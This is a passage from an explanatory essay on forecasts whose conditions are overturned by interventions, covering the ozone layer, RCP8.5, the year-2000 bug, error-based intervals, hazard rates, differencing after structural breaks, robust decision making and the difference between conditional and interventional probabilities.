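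So the simulation is good evidence that unlimited growth in CFCs would have been disastrous, but weaker evidence of how much damage the Montreal Protocol itself prevented. The scientists also found the politics hard to predict. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Protocol to work as well as it did.

### RCP8.5 and business as usual

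Climate scientists need assumptions about future emissions for their models, and in 2011 researchers published four standard pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating it would cause by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Its carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and its coal use grows fivefold.

RCP8.5 was a baseline scenario, so it assumed no new efforts to limit climate change. It also assumed an extreme expansion of fossil fuels, which put it at around the 90th percentile of the baselines then available. Many people nevertheless called it "business as usual", as if the world would follow it unless governments acted. Hausfather (2019) notes in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that RCP8.5's designers had warned against using it as the no-policy reference for the other three pathways.

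In a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway, as the most likely outcome. They argued that the pathway was becoming less plausible every year because clean energy was getting cheaper and the world's coal use had stopped growing. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to follow the pathway.

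Some climate scientists thought the commentary missed the point, or worried about how people would use it. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought this changed little. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid cuts had relied heavily on an earlier version of Hausfather's argument.

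Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) replied more directly in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions under RCP8.5 agreed with the historical record to within 1%, and that of the four pathways it was also the closest match to mid-century under current and stated policies. The historical agreement is weak evidence, since the four pathways had barely separated by 2020. The mid-century match was only approximate. Under an International Energy Agency scenario based on existing policies, total emissions by 2050 would be about 235 billion tonnes below RCP8.5 and 386 billion tonnes above the next pathway considered, RCP4.5. A newer set of scenarios contained pathways that fitted better than either. Schwalm and colleagues had a reasonable case for using RCP8.5 to study physical risks over the next few decades, but not for treating it as a forecast for 2100.

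In April 2026, the researchers who design the scenarios for the next assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change retired RCP8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judged emissions that high to be implausible now, because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. President Trump announced that UN climate scientists had admitted their projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", as Eos reported in *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. In *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, the energy commentator Michael Liebreich argues that the pathway was wrong from the start, because China's 2006 target for energy efficiency had already ended the rapid growth in coal power that it extrapolated.

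Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, give a rough answer to whether the world avoided RCP8.5 or was never heading there. The new medium scenario, which follows current policies, leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, 1.7°C less than RCP8.5. But the average baseline scenario led to only about 3.5°C, so about 1°C of that difference comes from RCP8.5 being warmer than the average baseline.

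| Comparison | Difference in warming by 2100 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 and the average baseline | 1.0°C | People treated an extreme scenario as the expected one |
| The average baseline and the new medium scenario | 0.7°C | Policy and cheaper clean technology |

On this estimate, about 40% of the difference is condition error, and the rest comes from choosing the wrong baseline. Hausfather and colleagues stress that nobody knows what the true baseline was. Many of the baselines they averaged date from the late 2010s and already included some of the fall in clean energy costs since 2011, so 0.7°C may be too low. Climate Action Tracker, a group that monitors climate policies, has lowered its projection from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026. No one can say how much of the improvement is due to climate policy. German and Japanese subsidies and Chinese investment helped make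 solar panels cheaper, but their price might have fallen anyway.

Global greenhouse gas emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, 0.1 billion less than in 2024, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). That drop is too small to show whether emissions have peaked. UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their latest pledges. Its 2026 report, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces in part, also found that fossil fuels grew more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years earlier, while solar and wind power outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts.

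The Global Carbon Project (2026) projects in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The fall is partly due to the Iran war, which cut oil use, so it may not last. Katz-Rosene (2026) finds in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, are running above even the highest of the main new scenarios.

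This reflects badly on the new scenarios but doesn't make RCP8.5 plausible again. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) reports that the final version of the highest new scenario has less than half of RCP8.5's carbon dioxide. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* put the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those in RCP8.5's successor at well below 1%. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give any such probability. They call plausibility a subjective judgement, and their own judgements assume that climate change does not disrupt the economy, an assumption that matters most in the scenarios with the most warming.

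### The year-2000 computer problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned that this could stop payrolls, bank transfers and power stations on 1 January 2000 unless organisations repaired their programs. The Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a resulting global recession at 70%. The consultancy Gartner estimated that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide, and the United States alone spent roughly $100 billion.

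Very little went wrong, though some of the faults were serious for the people affected. In Sheffield, for example, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But no power grid or banking system collapsed, and there was no recession.

Researchers had something like a control group for the year 2000 computer problem, which they don't have for the climate. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less on repairs than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. A few months before the deadline, many American schools had not finished their repairs, and an estimated 1.5 million small American businesses had done nothing. Both groups fared about as well as everyone else. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most organisations could have waited for their programs to fail and fixed them then.

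This comparison is the best evidence against the more alarming forecasts, but the light spenders differed from the heavy ones in other ways. Organisations had more reason to spend if they depended on large, old programs. A corner shop with one recent computer could safely ignore the problem, but that is little evidence about a bank running millions of lines of code from the 1970s. The light spenders also benefited from other people's repairs. When an American software company corrected its products, its customers in Italy got the corrections too, and countries that started late could copy methods that others had paid to develop. The difference in outcomes between the groups therefore understates what the repairs achieved in total.

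Engineers could also test the forecast in a way that epidemiologists and climate scientists can't, by copying an unrepaired program, setting its clock to 2000 and running it. Many programs failed in such tests, so the problem was real. But the recession forecasts depended on whether these failures would spread through supply chains and power grids or staff would work around them, and testing programs one at a time couldn't establish that.

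Repairs to large, old systems probably prevented a lot of expensive trouble, but the forecasts of general collapse would probably have been wrong even without them. People still disagree about how much of the money was well spent.

### When "we prevented it" protects a bad forecast

Excusing a wrong forecast on the grounds that people prevented the disaster can reward exaggeration, because the more a forecast overstates the danger, the more lives or money the warning appears to have saved. By that reasoning, CDC's forecast for Liberia would have looked like an even greater success if it had predicted a million cases by December instead of 226,000.

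Forecasters can make it harder to misuse the excuse that action changed the outcome by also publishing a forecast, with dates and quantities, of what will happen if people act. The CDC did this, so we can tell that its model was too pessimistic about Liberia regardless of what the treatment units achieved. RCP8.5 came with no forecast of how particular policies would affect coal use, so its defenders and critics can still argue about how much difference those policies made.

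The order of events also helps show whether an intervention turned a trend. If the trend turned before anyone intervened, the intervention can't have caused the turn, although expecting it may have. Comparison with places that did less helps too, if they were in as much danger and didn't benefit from what others did. Where neither kind of evidence is available, researchers can at best test the parts of the model separately, as chemists did with the reactions that destroy ozone. Even then, they have to assume what people would have done without the intervention.

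A mild outcome also doesn't show that the warning was false. The ozone layer survived because CFC production fell. Scientists had warned about what would happen if production continued, so the layer's survival doesn't prove that they exaggerated.

We cannot estimate from these cases how often interventions overturn forecasts. People remember Ebola, ozone, RCP8.5 and the year-2000 problem because somebody made an alarming prediction, others took expensive action, and the worst did not happen. Few people write histories of routine forecasts whose conditions held. Suppose that interventions overturned 20 of every 1,000 conditional forecasts, and that only those 20 became famous. A reader who knew only the famous cases would think that interventions always overturn forecasts, when the true rate was 2%. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to list forecasts when they are published, before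 anyone knows which will become famous, and then follow all of them, as some projects did with their scenario projections for Covid-19.

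## How can a forecast allow for events it does not list?

Forecasters can't list everything that might make a forecast wrong, but they can still allow for some of what they leave out. They can widen the range around the forecast, set aside some probability for a mistake or an intervention, or correct the forecast quickly when something changes. People who act on a forecast can also choose a plan that would still work if the forecast were wrong.

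### Intervals built from past errors

The simplest method starts with the errors of earlier forecasts. The forecaster takes forecasts made equally far ahead, subtracts each from its outcome, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. The result, the root mean squared error, measures the typical size of an error. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 68% of outcomes will fall within one root mean squared error of the forecast, and about 95% within two.

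The US Federal Reserve publishes ranges of this kind with its policymakers' projections, based on the errors that several private and government forecasters made over the previous 20 years. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts, also uses past errors to draw its fan charts, which show shaded bands spreading out from a central forecast.

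This method has the advantage of counting every past error, whatever caused it. A range based on errors in 20 years of budget forecasts allows for tax acts and recessions that no forecaster saw coming. Ranges calculated from a model's own formula don't do this. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, warn that most such formulas assume the model is right, and can be "wildly wrong" when it isn't. They compare two models that forecast GDP from 1990 to 2030. The central forecasts are nearly the same, but one model assumes that GDP always returns to a fixed trend, while the other assumes that every shock has a permanent effect. The second model's range is far wider and keeps growing. Almost all outcomes up to 2016 fell within the narrow range, but Castle and Hendry advise caution because the assumption of a fixed trend is rarely satisfactory.

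Past errors reflect only the kinds of surprise that have already happened. If a forecaster has 20 past errors and the next one comes from the same process, each of the 21 is equally likely to be the largest. The next error therefore has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being the largest yet, and the past errors give little idea of how much larger it might be. Long forecasts also provide very few independent errors, since 40 years contain only four separate decades.

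The choice of period matters too. Suppose that 19 of the 20 errors were 1 percentage point and that one, in a crisis, was 8 points. The root mean squared error is then

√((19 × 1² + 8²)/20) = √4.15 ≈ 2.0 points

When the crisis drops out of the 20-year record, this figure falls to 1 point and the published range halves, although another crisis may be just as likely as before. The Federal Reserve's ranges widened instead. David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip, who documented its method in 2017, found that estimated uncertainty about economic activity and interest rates was considerably greater than before the financial crisis, so the ranges had widened only after people needed wider ones.

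A structural break also puts the whole forecast range in the wrong place. In the earlier example of inflation whose mean shifts from 2% to 6%, the forecasts were 2 points too low in every period. If the random shocks have a standard deviation of 1 point, a range that used to contain 95% of outcomes will contain only about half.

The method works better the more the future resembles the record. Farmer and Lafond could check the ranges around their cost forecasts against thousands of past errors. A central bank has far fewer errors to learn from, all from one economy.

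### A catch-all for flawed arguments

Forecasters can also allow for the possibility that their own reasoning is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of disaster is really the probability of disaster if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

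This also uses the law of total probability, but it divides cases by whether the argument is sound or flawed, rather than by whether the holding condition survives or fails. A forecast can go wrong because its argument is flawed or because the holding condition fails.

In their main example, a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

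P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The chance of catastrophe is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the estimate.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. If T, M and C mean that each of these is adequate, and calculation errors are independent of the other two, then

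P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Each part has failed in famous cases. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats it from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

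Records of errors give a rough idea of how common flaws are. A study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flawed papers is probably higher. But biomedical papers may be a poor guide to arguments in physics, and many flaws make no difference to a paper's conclusion.

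Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York would create "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the chance of producing a dangerous particle of this kind below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

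1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003

That is more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a significant flaw in the safety case. It had relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. That experts had missed the flaw supports Ord and colleagues' concern, but the experiment still looked safe after the correction. The chance of disaster given a flawed argument may therefore be very small.

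That chance is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table varies only that chance and keeps the other figures from the main example.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 1 billion |

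Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea how likely the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would be to cause a disaster if the argument for its safety were flawed. They ask how low that probability would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. If people would tolerate an average of 1,000 expected deaths, and the world has 6.5 billion people, the overall chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody should assume a figure that low without a further argument. The collider has since run without destroying the Earth, but this is little evidence about who was right, because the result would almost certainly have been the same even if the risk had been one in a million.

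The method is more convincing as a warning against extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed were only one in a billion. The overall probability could then be below 10⁻⁴⁰ only if the chance of a flaw were below 10⁻³¹, and no human argument is that reliable.

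Forecasters can reduce the allowance for flaws by adding independent arguments. If two arguments for the same conclusion each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Mangano and Steven Giddings used several arguments in this way in their analysis. They argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, and that if they didn't, similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But two arguments are less independent than they look if both rely on the same theory or the same people checked them.

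For everyday forecasts, this catch-all usually pulls the probability towards the middle. Suppose a model gives an election candidate a 95% chance of winning, but there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the candidate's chance is 50%. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.905. Ord and colleagues note that the adjustment hardly matters for moderate probabilities when flaws are rare, since it might change 10% to 10.001%. But it can matter for models of elections or economies, which go wrong much more often than one time in a thousand.

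### A hazard rate for intervention

Forecasters can allow for interventions without specifying them by using a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. If the chance of an intervention is *h* each year, the forecast's assumption of no intervention holds for *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*. At 10% a year, this is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 after five years and 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 after ten.

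Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 without an intervention and 0.3 with one. The five-year forecast is then

0.8 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.41 ≈ 0.60

With the same two probabilities, the ten-year forecast is about 0.47. The calculation assumes that an intervention has its full effect whenever it comes. If an intervention takes two years to work, one in the last two years of a five-year forecast will not affect the outcome, so the condition only has to hold for the first three years. The five-year forecast is then 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.66.

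The method takes little effort and makes the forecaster's assumption about interventions explicit, but the rate is hard to choose. Forecasters usually take it from a reference class, a group of past cases they consider similar, and different classes can give very different rates.

*Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017) sorts Hendry's list of 55 major events in UK and world history by type. The list includes 11 dramatic shifts, 19 advances in technology and medicine, and 9 changes of policy regime. The counts for all the types add up to 61, perhaps because some events belong to more than one type. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* reports breaks in UK GDP in roughly 15% of years since 1880. Hendry and Mizon cite Robert Barro, who counted 84 "consumption disasters" (falls of more than 10% in consumption per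 person) in 21 countries over about 150 years.

More than one event can happen in a year, so with an average of *λ* events a year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*λt*). The table treats Hendry's list as covering 1860 to 2016 and applies each rate to the event with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3.

| Reference class | Events a year | Chance of none in five years | Five-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
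| Consumption disasters, per country | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Changes of policy regime | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Advances in technology and medicine | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Breaks in UK GDP | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| All 55 major events | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

The forecast ranges from 0.39 to 0.74 without any change in the model. Some of these classes are clearly unsuitable for a particular question. The invention of a vaccine, for example, has no obvious relevance to a forecast of the exchange rate. A class is easier to choose when the forecaster states which events would break the condition and counts only those. For a budget forecast, these would be large tax and spending acts, which are much more common than changes of policy regime.

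Even with a suitable reference class, the estimated rate depends on the period counted. Consumption disasters became much rarer after the Second World War. A forecaster cannot determine by counting whether to use the full 150 years, which assumes that great wars remain as likely as they used to be, or only the years since 1945, which assumes that the peace among rich countries will last.

The fact that an event has not happened yet rarely justifies giving it a rate of zero. If a condition has held for 50 years without a break, a common rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary year with a break and one without, which gives a rate of 1/52, or about 2% a year. The record is also compatible with a much higher rate, since a yearly risk of nearly 6% would still leave a 5% chance of 50 years without a break.

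When forecasters are unsure of the rate, they should average the survival probabilities, not the rates. Suppose the yearly rate is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. Using the average rate of 12.5% gives a 26% chance that the condition survives ten years. The correct chance is 35%, the average of 0.95¹⁰ and 0.8¹⁰. If the condition survives for a long time, the lower rate was probably the true one.

Some economists have built regime-switching models, a more elaborate use of hazard rates in which the economy moves between states such as growth and recession with estimated probabilities. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* reports that their performance has not been spectacular, even compared with forecasts that use only a variable's own past, partly because the timing of each switch is hard to predict. A hazard rate can help people judge how much to trust a five-year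 forecast, but it can't identify the year in which a break will occur.

### Are these probabilities invented?

Some economists think nobody should put numbers on events like these. Hendry, citing Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, writes that some events are so unpredictable that nobody can give them reasonable probabilities. DeMartino (2021), in *The specter of irreparable ignorance*, quotes Keynes on the chances of a European war and on the price of copper 20 years ahead: "We simply do not know". On this view, adding a 10% yearly hazard rate makes a forecast look scientific without making it any better informed.

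The usual reply is that ignoring unlisted events amounts to giving them a probability of zero. A rough figure of 10% a year may be wrong, but for most forecasts about society it is probably closer to the truth than zero.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when people can't avoid a choice, because doing nothing is itself one of the options, they have to work with whatever rough and disputed probabilities the experts can give them. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on, but their managers still had to decide whether to launch. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off.

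The reply is convincing when a forecaster claims to give an unconditional probability. It doesn't apply to a forecaster who states that a figure such as 0.8 holds only if nobody intervenes, because that forecaster has made no claim about interventions. But anyone who uses the forecast to make a decision then has to judge how likely an intervention is.

An invented figure is most harmful when it looks like a measurement, and forecasters can avoid this by working backwards from the decision. Suppose a company will build a factory only if the event in the example has at least a 50% chance of happening within five years. The event's probability is 0.3 + 0.5*s*, where *s* is the chance that nobody intervenes, so *s* must be at least 0.4, which means a hazard rate of at most about 17% a year. The company then needs to know only whether the rate is above or below 17%. In the table of reference classes,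 only the broadest one gives a rate that high. If people's estimates fell on both sides of 17%, the company would know that its decision depended on a guess.

A further worry is that if people have to count every conceivable disaster, they will never be allowed to do anything. Ord and colleagues discuss dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove won't destroy the world. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils, but it leaves open how plausible a mechanism must be before people have to take it seriously. The allowance for unlisted events should therefore depend on evidence, such as how often similar forecasts have failed.

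### Correcting a forecast after a break

Forecasters who don't want to guess the chance of a break can instead make sure that their forecasts recover quickly from one. The earlier section on structural breaks used a simple autoregressive model, in which inflation moves part of the way back to its mean *μ* each period:

*y*(*t*) = *μ* + *ρ*(*y*(*t*−1) − *μ*) + *ε*(*t*)

After the mean shifts, this model goes wrong by the same amount every period because it keeps pulling the forecast back to the old mean. Differencing removes the problem. The forecaster writes the same equation for the previous period and subtracts it, which gives

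*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t*−1) = *ρ*(*y*(*t*−1) − *y*(*t*−2)) + *ε*(*t*) − *ε*(*t*−1)

The new forecast is the latest value plus *ρ* times the latest change, *y*(*t*−1) + *ρ*(*y*(*t*−1) − *y*(*t*−2)), and no longer includes the mean. The table applies it to the earlier example, in which *ρ* is 0.5, the mean shifts from 2% to 6%, and there are no further random shocks.

| Period after the shift | Outcome | Error of the original model | Error of the differenced model |
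|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 5% | 2 points | 0 |
| 3 | 5.5% | 2 points | 0 |
| 4 | 5.75% | 2 points | 0 |

The differenced model misses the shift just as badly in the first period, since nobody has seen it yet. Castle and Hendry say that no known method can protect a forecast against a shift that comes after the forecast is published. By the second period, the latest data include the shift, so the differenced model follows it even if the forecaster doesn't know what happened.

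However, differencing makes the random error larger in normal times. The original model's one-step error is *ε*(*t*), with variance *σ*². The differenced model's error is *ε*(*t*) − *ε*(*t*−1), which has variance 2*σ*² because the two shocks are independent. Roughly speaking, the differenced model carries last period's random shock forward as if it were part of a lasting change.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often breaks occur and how large they are. Let *b* be the original model's bias after a break, and *q* the share of periods in which it is still making that error after the first miss. Both models miss the first period by the same amount, so that part cancels out. Differencing gives a lower average squared error if

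*q* × *b*² > *σ*²

If the bias is twice the standard deviation of the shocks, differencing is better when the forecaster would otherwise forecast with that bias uncorrected for more than a quarter of the time. If the forecaster would notice the bias and repair the model within a few periods, keeping the original model and watching its errors may be better.

*Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* tests the method on M1, a measure of the money in cash and current accounts, after a 1984 British law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. People began to hold much more money in these accounts, but an older model left out this interest. Almost none of the 95% ranges for its 20 one-quarter-ahead forecasts contained the outcome, and it forecast a large fall in money holdings during their largest recorded rise. Differencing the same model removed the systematic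 error but widened its ranges.

A model that included the new interest payments did better still. Its errors had a standard deviation of 1.19%, compared with 2.25% for a simple method that repeated the latest growth rate. The simple method had a smaller average error, close to zero compared with 0.9%, but its individual forecasts were much less accurate. The better model did use some data from the quarter it was forecasting, which a real forecaster would not have had. Even so, understanding the cause of a break can improve forecasts if the forecaster finds it in time.

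Differencing helped less in Hendry and Mizon's test on Japanese exports during the financial crisis. It reduced the root mean squared error of the monthly forecasts from 0.124 to 0.098 on a logarithmic scale, or by about a fifth. The differenced model avoided long runs of errors in one direction but overshot when exports changed course. Before the crisis, its typical error had been nearly twice as large as the original model's, so differencing sacrifices a lot of accuracy if the next break is far off.

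Faulty data are another problem. The latest economic figures are often provisional, and a forecaster can't tell a mistake in them from a break until more figures come in. With *ρ* at 0.5, if the latest inflation figure is 1 point too high, the original model's forecast will be half a point too high and the differenced model's 1.5 points too high.

Combining methods reduces these risks. Castle and Hendry report that, in simulations, averaging the forecasts of an economic model, a quickly adapting method and a simple autoregressive model often came close to the lowest average squared error. They advise leaving out very bad methods first. But averaging can't anticipate a break either, and all of these corrections work best for forecasts that people can update every month or quarter. They are of little use to someone who must decide today whether to build a reservoir that will take ten years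 to finish.

### Plans that need no single probability

People making long-term decisions can look for a plan that works tolerably well in many possible futures. In scenario planning, they identify the uncertainties that matter most, write a few contrasting accounts of how these might turn out, and consider how their plans would fare in each. They don't need to say which account is most likely. The oil company Shell became famous for this in the 1970s because its planners had considered a sharp rise in oil prices before the one in 1973. Shell's success made the method popular, but it is weak evidence that the method works, because few people write about the many scenarios that never helped anyone.

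Three or four scenarios also cover only a small part of what might happen. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making partly to address this. Analysts first agree with the decision makers on the goals, options and main uncertainties. They then simulate each plan by computer in hundreds or thousands of futures and search the results for the conditions that make the plan fail. Finally, they change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again.

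One way to compare plans is by regret, the difference between a plan's cost in a given future and the cost of the cheapest plan for that future. Suppose a town is choosing the size of a water plant and would face the following total costs, in millions of dollars, including the cost of any shortages.

| Plan | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small plant | 10 | 30 | 100 | 50 |
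| Large plant | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Small plant with room to expand | 15 | 35 | 65 | 15 |

The expandable plant is not the cheapest choice in any of the three futures, but it has by far the smallest maximum regret. Probabilities still matter, because the expandable plant costs $5 million more than the small one if demand is low or medium, and $35 million less if it is high. If the town is confident that the chance of high demand is below one in eight, and wants the lowest average cost, it should build the small plant.

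DeMartino, who thinks nobody can reliably establish even what caused past economic events, supports this kind of planning. He argues that accounts of alternative worlds are fictions, and that we should judge them by how well they help us prepare for an unpredictable future. That is sensible advice for deciding which scenarios to consider. But preparing for every imaginable future costs too much, so planners still need some idea of which ones could really happen before they decide where to spend money.

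The expandable plant helps only if the town notices in time that it needs more capacity. Such plans therefore include signposts, which are measurements people use to decide when to change what they are doing. The town might decide now to begin expanding the plant when demand reaches 80% of its capacity, so that the new part is ready before water runs short.

In a 2010 study, Lempert and David Groves applied robust decision making to the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. They found that the existing plan could become very expensive if rainfall declined sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain refilled the region's groundwater. They then tested a version in which the agency would monitor the balance between supply and demand and add to the plan if it foresaw shortages. This version became very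 expensive in far fewer simulated futures than the existing plan. Starting groundwater storage and water recycling earlier reduced the number further.

This result comes from simulated futures and doesn't show how the agency's plan performed in practice. It also depends on which futures Lempert and Groves chose to simulate. If they had included more dry ones, the existing plan would have failed more often, so counting the failures weights the futures, even though nobody called the weights probabilities. Their simulations, like any others, also left out events that nobody had thought of.

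The signpost partly makes up for that. The agency would watch for a shortage of water, whatever its cause, so it could respond to one that came from a new industry or a change in the law as well as one from drought. This works for problems that develop over several years, because the agency needs time to capture more storm water or persuade people to use less. If an earthquake cut off its imported water overnight, the signpost would change too late to help, and the agency would have to rely on the water it had already stored.

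## How well can the effect of a stated intervention be forecast?

People deciding whether to intervene need a forecast of what their intervention would do. Even complete, accurate records of similar interventions can mislead them, because people usually intervene for a reason, and that reason may also affect the outcome.

### Observing and doing

P(Y|X) is the probability of Y once we learn that X happened. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X happen, regardless of what would otherwise have determined X. The draft textbook chapter *Interventional Reasoning* calls the first a conditional forecast and the second an interventional forecast. In everyday speech, "if X, then Y" can mean either.

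Suppose coastal officials sometimes order an evacuation before a storm. They usually know how severe the storm will be, and evacuation saves lives in both severe and mild storms.

| Storm | Share of storms | How often officials order evacuation | Chance of deaths with evacuation | Chance of deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.2 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mild | 0.8 | 10% | 0.04 | 0.05 |

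Officials order evacuation in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 of all storms. The records then show

P(deaths | evacuation) = (0.18 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.04)/0.26 = 0.22

P(deaths | no evacuation) = (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.72 × 0.05)/0.74 = 0.06

Deaths follow 22% of evacuations and only 6% of non-evacuations, so evacuating seems to more than triple the risk. The reason is that 69% of evacuations take place in severe storms, compared with 3% of non-evacuations. To find out what evacuation does, the forecaster has to give severe storms the same weight in both cases:

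P(deaths | do(evacuation)) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.09

P(deaths | do(no evacuation)) = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

Always ordering evacuation would lead to deaths in 9% of storms, and never ordering it in 14%. In general, if *Z* stands for everything that affects both the decision and the outcome,

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, *z*) P(*z*|X)

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ P(Y|X, *z*) P(*z*)

The two formulas differ only in the weights. The second requires the forecaster to know everything in *Z*. If officials were also quicker to evacuate towns with weak sea walls, and the walls weren't in the records, adjusting for the storm's severity would remove only part of the error.

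The 22% figure is still right for some purposes. A hospital manager who hears that officials have ordered an evacuation should put the probability of deaths at 22%, because the order is evidence about the storm. Anyone combining conditional forecasts into an unconditional one also needs the observed probabilities. The result is 0.22 × 0.26 + 0.06 × 0.74, or about 0.10, which is the actual share of storms with deaths. The same calculation with 0.09 and 0.14 would give 0.13.

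The forecaster also has to state exactly what action someone will take. A government can pass a law requiring masks, but it can't directly make people wear them. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, cite a study in Kenya in which 12% of people said they did not wear a mask, while observers found that nearly 90% were not complying. A forecast of the effect of universal mask wearing is therefore a poor forecast of the effect of the law. Memon and colleagues add that an intervention can change how many people get tested, so reported cases may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the spread of the disease.

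### Conditional prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and people read the price as the event's probability. In a conditional market, the organisers refund all trades if a stated condition is not met. The prices in two such markets, one for each option, seem to show which option would turn out better. The economist Robin Hanson proposed "futarchy", a form of government that would use such markets to choose policies.

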